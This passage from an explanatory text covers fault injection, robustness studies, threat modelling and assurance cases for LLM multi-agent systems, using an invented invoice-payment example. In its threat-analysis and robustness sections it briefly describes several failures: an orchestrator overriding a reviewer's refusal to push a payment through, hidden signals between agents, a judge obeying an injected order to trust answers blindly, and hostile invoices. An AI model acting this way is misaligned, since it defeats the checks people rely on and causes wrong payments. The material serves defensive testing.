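The company in the invoice example learned how well it could recover only after €1,250 had gone to a fraudster. It could have learned much of this earlier through fault injection, for example by putting a false account number into a copy of the system and watching what happened. Such tests show how a system responds only to the faults that testers choose, so deciding to deploy it also requires an argument about other faults.

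### How a fault-injection experiment works

A tester chooses a fault, where to introduce it and how long it lasts. The place determines which parts the test covers. If the tester changes an amount after the intake agent has read the invoice, the test covers the later checks but not that reading. Duration matters because a retry may get past a *transient* fault, which happens once, but not a *permanent* fault, which lasts until someone repairs the cause. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes.

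The tester then runs the same tasks with and without the fault, because agents sometimes fail even when no fault is injected. A careful tester also runs them with the injection software switched on but changing nothing, to check that the software itself doesn't affect the results.

Tests need to measure failure, detection and recovery separately. A system may detect a fault but be unable to repair it, or repair the immediate error and still deliver the wrong result.

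### A test for the invoice group

Suppose the company wants to know whether its redesigned group would catch another amount 100 times too large. It takes 200 past invoices whose correct amounts it knows, all billed against orders large enough that the spending limit wouldn't stop the wrong payment. It runs them through a copy of the group with a dummy payment tool. A program multiplies the amount by 100 after the intake agent's form passes its format check. If the reviewer refuses an invoice, the intake agent reads the page again.

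The company runs every invoice once with the fault and once without it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| What happened | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody flagged the amount, and the group paid correctly | 192 | 0 |
| Nobody flagged the amount, and the group paid the wrong sum | 2 | 40 |
| The reviewer flagged it, and the group then paid correctly | 0 | 120 |
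| The reviewer flagged it, and the invoice went to a clerk | 6 | 30 |
| The reviewer flagged it, but the group still paid the wrong sum | 0 | 10 |

The group detected 160 of the 200 faults (80%) and corrected 120 of those by itself (75%). It paid the wrong sum 50 times (25%), compared with 1% without the fault. A better check could prevent the 40 undetected errors, while the other 10 need a better repair procedure. The check also raised six false alarms, which took up clerks' time.

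This test probably makes the reviewer look better than it is. The program alters easy and hard invoices alike, but a real intake agent makes most of its mistakes on the hard ones, which the reviewer may also misread. The company should therefore report results separately for unusual formats and poor scans.

### When one agent's tools fail

*ChaosLLM*, Iannillo's workshop paper for the 2025 International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE), tested a single agent on five simple questions, such as how much €150 was worth in dollars at an exchange rate of 1.1. The agent had tools such as a calculator and a date lookup, and fault-injection software made them fail in one of five ways for the whole run. Testing three OpenAI models with three repetitions gave 225 runs, or 45 for each fault.

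| Tool fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

The agent usually ignored a garbled result, but it passed on a slightly wrong one more than half the time. Slow replies did no harm because the 60-second time limit left enough time for them. When a tool never replied, most runs timed out, so a harness needs its own timer to abandon the call.

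The o3 model answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 55% for a smaller model. Iannillo attributes o3's lead to its ability to manage without simple tools. In every run where a tool was unresponsive and the answer was still correct, the agent had never called that tool. That ability wouldn't help the records agent, which can't work out the balance of a purchase order from general knowledge.

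### Faults inside a group of agents

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. It rewrote prompts, for example to give one agent two conflicting roles. It also intercepted agents' outputs to insert false facts, remove information or corrupt tool calls, and rerouted messages so that they arrived repeatedly, went in circles or reached the wrong agents.

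MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, wrote 164 short programs. Table-Critic, in which a judge checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for revision, answered 400 questions about tables. Camel attempted 251 tasks in a simulated online shop. All three systems ran on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Without faults, DeepSeek-V3 did worse than GPT-5 on every job.

The main measure is a robustness score, which takes the tasks the system completes without a fault and gives the share it also completes with a fault. The ranges below cover the two models.

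| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that the agents can't carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An agent with orders to trust another's output blindly | 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% |

Table-Critic's revision loop probably explains part of its lead, which fits the earlier evidence that checks can matter as much as topology. But writing programs and answering questions about tables are different tasks, so the scores don't isolate the loop's effect. The low scores for vague requests are also hard to interpret, because if a tester replaces "sort by revenue, descending" with "organise the data appropriately", even a perfect system may not guess what the user wanted.

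Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Camel succeeded on only 33–38% of its tasks in the fault-free runs, and it might have failed some of the tasks it completed on a second attempt, even without faults. Repeating the fault-free runs would have shown how many.

GPT-5, the stronger model, helped against some faults and made others worse. When MetaGPT's agents received false facts, the robustness score was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often compared the facts with the original task. In the blind trust test, Table-Critic's judge was told to accept every answer without checking. GPT-5 followed the instruction and scored 6%, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and scored 71%. Ignoring bad instructions is a poor reason for a company to choose a model, since the model may ignore good ones too. The company can instead put the most important checks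 in conventional software, which a changed prompt can't switch off.

Jia and colleagues also measured how often a fault triggered a protective response, how often the response fixed the immediate error, and how often the task then succeeded. For faulty tool calls, automatic retries and similar mechanisms responded at least 85% of the time and fixed the call whenever they did, but the lowest task success rate afterwards was just over 61%. MetaGPT's fixed rules caught every duplicated, circular or misdirected message, and over 93% of the affected tasks succeeded.

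However, the response rate does not always measure detection. For the blind trust fault, the rate was 100% in every system, even those where no task succeeded, because the fault itself changed the prompt that counted as the response. The invoice test avoids this problem by counting a fault as detected only if someone or something flags the amount before payment.

### Faults taken from bug reports

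Testers who invent their own faults may choose unrealistic ones. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues collected discussions of bugs and fixes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. A language model sorted 57,240 of these by the type and duration of the failure. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand and agreed closely with each other.

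About 71% of the faults in the resulting mix were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent. These percentages are based on what people report on GitHub, where lasting faults are probably over-represented, and they don't measure how often tools fail in use. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress test.

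The experiment used 25 tasks and two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task in three agent frameworks and under three conditions: no injection software, software that changed nothing, and software that injected faults. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. A smaller language model scored each completed run out of 10.

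Faults cut the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so an alarm triggered only by crashes would have missed most of the damage. Some of the drop may have been unavoidable, because an agent can't complete a task if its only source of data is permanently down. In such cases, the company would want to know whether the agent reports the problem.

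Agents sometimes didn't use the tools at all, which hid the problem. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for using appropriate tools. Agents also skipped the tools in runs without faults, so the faults were not the main cause of this behavior.

The evidence is too weak to support the paper's subtitle, "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better, so either model could have a large advantage. The larger model also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the time limit, and a larger model is usually slower on the same hardware, so speed may explain some of that gap.

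The framework may matter more than size, but this evidence is also weak. Runs in the LangChain framework lost the least quality. Runs in a framework that plans several tool calls at a time lost 0.93 points more, a barely statistically significant difference. They also met 8.6 faults on average, compared with 2.3 in LangChain, so they may have done worse because they made more calls.

The study did not test groups of agents, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults it injected were temporary. Together with MAS-FIRE, it gives a company good reason to test its own combination of model and framework instead of assuming that a larger model will handle faults.

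### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the company processes 300 test invoices and finds no wrong payments. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a company's system completes 300 test runs without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At 1,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate means ten wrong payments a month, so 300 clean runs may not be enough.

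The calculation depends on several assumptions.

- *The runs are independent.* If the company tests 30 invoices ten times each, and the agents handle an invoice the same way every time, it has only 30 independent results and a bound of 9.5%. In the chemical-hazard study, one model got the same three chemicals wrong in all ten runs.
- *The test invoices are representative.* Three hundred British invoices reveal little about German ones.
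- *The test catches every failure.* If a judge misses half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles to about 2%.
- *The system stays the same.* *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that testing with a changed prompt or a new tool is effectively testing a different agent.

The assumption that test inputs are representative fails when an attacker searches for a wording that works. Benchmarks such as TAMAS don't capture this search because they measure resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The company can hire testers who change their approach after each failed attempt (*red teaming*). If the testers haven't succeeded after a week, the company has learned something about how much effort an attack takes, but it still doesn't know the probability that one will succeed.

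### What security benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks can't easily replace the company's own tests. Yang and colleagues found that few security evaluations isolate the effect of interaction, and that many of the 44 works they audited describe their tests incompletely. Thirty-eight report which agents could communicate and 32 give information about the models, but only 18 state exactly how many agents took part. Forty-two evaluate an attack or other failure, but only 16 of those also evaluate a defence.

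Thirty-nine works compare at least two conditions, such as a system with and without a defence. But their tasks, logs and scoring programs use different formats, so a tester usually has to write an adapter to run an attack from one benchmark in another.

Yang and colleagues ask researchers to state what each success rate measures. If a hostile invoice misleads two of five agents in every run but never causes a payment, the attack's success rate is 40% per agent and 0% per run. They also ask for separate figures on ordinary work, because a group that refuses every invoice would resist every fraud but also fail to pay legitimate invoices.

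### Deciding which faults to test

Engineers often choose which faults to test through *failure-mode analysis*, in which they ask how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report lists six failure modes that arise when agents work together under one organisation's control.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example in the invoice group |
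|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents pass on and reinforce an error | €1,250 becomes €125,000 at every step |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information | Nobody sees the deduction on page two |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models fail on the same input | Three intake agents misread the same format |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt one another's mistakes | Reviewers talk a doubtful colleague into approving |
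| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what another knows | The reviewer assumes that the records agent opened the invoice |
| Mixed motives | Agents' separate goals produce a poor joint result | An intake agent scored on speed sends incomplete forms |

The list deliberately leaves out hostile agents, so the company also needs a *threat analysis*, which starts from what an attacker wants and can reach. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guides, has one on threat analysis for multi-agent systems. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 additions to it in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judge that the guide covers 7 of these only in part and the other 10 not at all.

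One proposed addition is a planning agent overriding the objections of a checker below it. For example, the invoice group's orchestrator might push a payment through despite the reviewer's refusal because the invoice is due on Friday. Another is damage done by a security filter. A filter that rewrites messages to remove hostile instructions might also remove the note about damaged boxes. Others include hidden signals between agents and flawed evaluations that reward bad behaviour.

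Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt support the additions with short scenarios but don't estimate how likely each one is. A longer list helps a company think of more tests, but its length doesn't show that it is complete.

### Testing in stages

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report recommends testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The company could begin with a simulation using invented invoices, then run real past invoices through a closed copy of the system. It could then run a pilot in which the group pays a few suppliers under close supervision, and finally move to full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the company should find out why before going further.

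A pilot can make a system look safer than it will be in full deployment, because people are watching it more closely. If a clerk checks every payment during the pilot, the clerk may fix misunderstandings between agents that would otherwise cause losses. The company should count each correction as a failure of the agents, even if no money was lost.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This doesn't work when there are no failures, because any factor times zero is zero. The company could instead apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, that bound is about 1%, so a factor of 5 would give a planning figure of about 5%. The factor is a judgement, but writing it down lets others challenge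 it.

The human reviewers need testing too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests slipping known errors into the work they approve and measuring how many they catch. The clerks in the invoice group should take this test at their normal workload, since someone who catches nine errors out of ten on a quiet morning may catch far fewer at the end of the month.

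### When other companies' agents join in

The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues also comes from the Gradient Institute. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it, but the report doesn't commit the government to any policy. It divides systems into three tiers according to who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls them all. In the second, several organisations follow shared rules, as in an online marketplace. The third is open environments, where an agent may meet unfamiliar agents and no common authority exists.

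A company can move to a different tier without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to write invoices and answer questions about them, the invoice group becomes part of a larger system that the company doesn't fully control. The company can't run the supplier's agent in its own test environment or inspect the agent's instructions.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations with shared rules also share a test environment and take part in joint tests. These tests could include conflicts of interest that a company would never create among its own agents, such as a supplier's agent that exaggerates the urgency of a payment. If joint testing isn't possible, a company can build imitations of its suppliers' agents, but tests with these are less reliable because they depend on the company's guesses about how the real agents behave.

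The report draws on published research and conversations with a selection of companies. Those conversations suggest that few organisations had deliberately connected agents across business functions by mid-2026, so there is little operating experience to check the report's recommendations against.

### Building an assurance case

Showing that a system is fit for use takes an argument as well as test results. An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects the results to a claim. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required similar documents, called safety cases. The company's main claim might be that the group pays the right amount to the right supplier, with no more than one wrong payment in 1,000. The company would support that claim with narrower ones.

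| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payment program can send money | Attempts to pay by every other route | A new tool or login |
| The program takes account numbers only from the supplier register | Tests and a review of its code | An update to the program |
| Staff confirm every change to the register | Audits and fake requests for changes | A new procedure or new staff |
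| The reviewer catches most wrong amounts | The fault-injection test | A new model, prompt or invoice format |

The last column matters because an assurance case can go out of date even if nobody edits it. A model provider may update its model, and Kraishan's census found that many MCP servers change what they advertise without notice. The company could record the version of every model, prompt and tool in the case, and repeat the relevant tests whenever one changes. Having as few claims as possible depend on the agents also helps. Here, a new model affects only the last claim, so the company can rerun the 200 invoices without reviewing the other claims.

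The case can also expose a gap in the evidence. In the invented test, the reviewer missed 20% of the wrong amounts, so a limit of one wrong payment in 1,000 is believable only if the intake agent rarely makes such errors. The company would need to measure how often the agent makes them.

Assurance is harder for a general-purpose assistant. Reid and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment expects a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for an agent that accepts any request. Many such projects therefore never get past the experimental stage, and those that do usually have tight limits on what the agent may do. Reid and colleagues suggest either approving each of the agent's plans separately or letting the agent build a track record as an apprentice would, though they note that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for its mistakes.

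### Can the remaining risk be given a number?

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the defences are in place. A simple estimate of the expected yearly loss multiplies how often each fault occurs (f), the chance that it gets past the defences (q) and the average loss when it does (c), then adds the results:

expected loss = Σ f × q × c

Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month, and the intake agent gets the amount wrong by a factor of 100 on two of them. The test put the chance that such an error leads to a wrong payment at 25%, so about six of the 24 errors in a year would get through. If the company can't recover an average of €3,000 per wrong payment, it loses about €18,000 a year. A new check that stops 90% of these payments would save about €16,200 of that.

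The argument for such estimates is that companies have to decide how much to spend on defences anyway, and a calculation makes their assumptions visible. The calculation also gives fault injection a clear use, which is to estimate q even when the fault is too rare to study in normal operation.

The usual objection is that the inputs are unknown. The company may never have counted hundredfold errors, and the value of q comes from artificial faults that the reviewer may catch more easily than real ones. Multiplying uncertain numbers can give a result that looks precise but is unreliable. The formula can also hide common causes of failure, for example when the same problem makes both the intake agent and the reviewer fail on the same invoices.

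Estimating a range instead of a single figure partly addresses this objection. If the true number of errors is between 0.5 and 8 a month, the expected loss is between €4,500 and €72,000 a year. That range is too wide for a budget, but a check that costs €1,000 a year is worth buying at either end. If the check cost €20,000 a year, the company would need to count the errors before deciding whether to buy it.

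Ranges help much less with attacks, because past counts are a poor guide to future ones. The company has more control over c. It could cap total payments to any supplier's account at €2,000 in the first week after a change of bank details, which would limit the loss per account even if nobody can estimate the chance of fraud.
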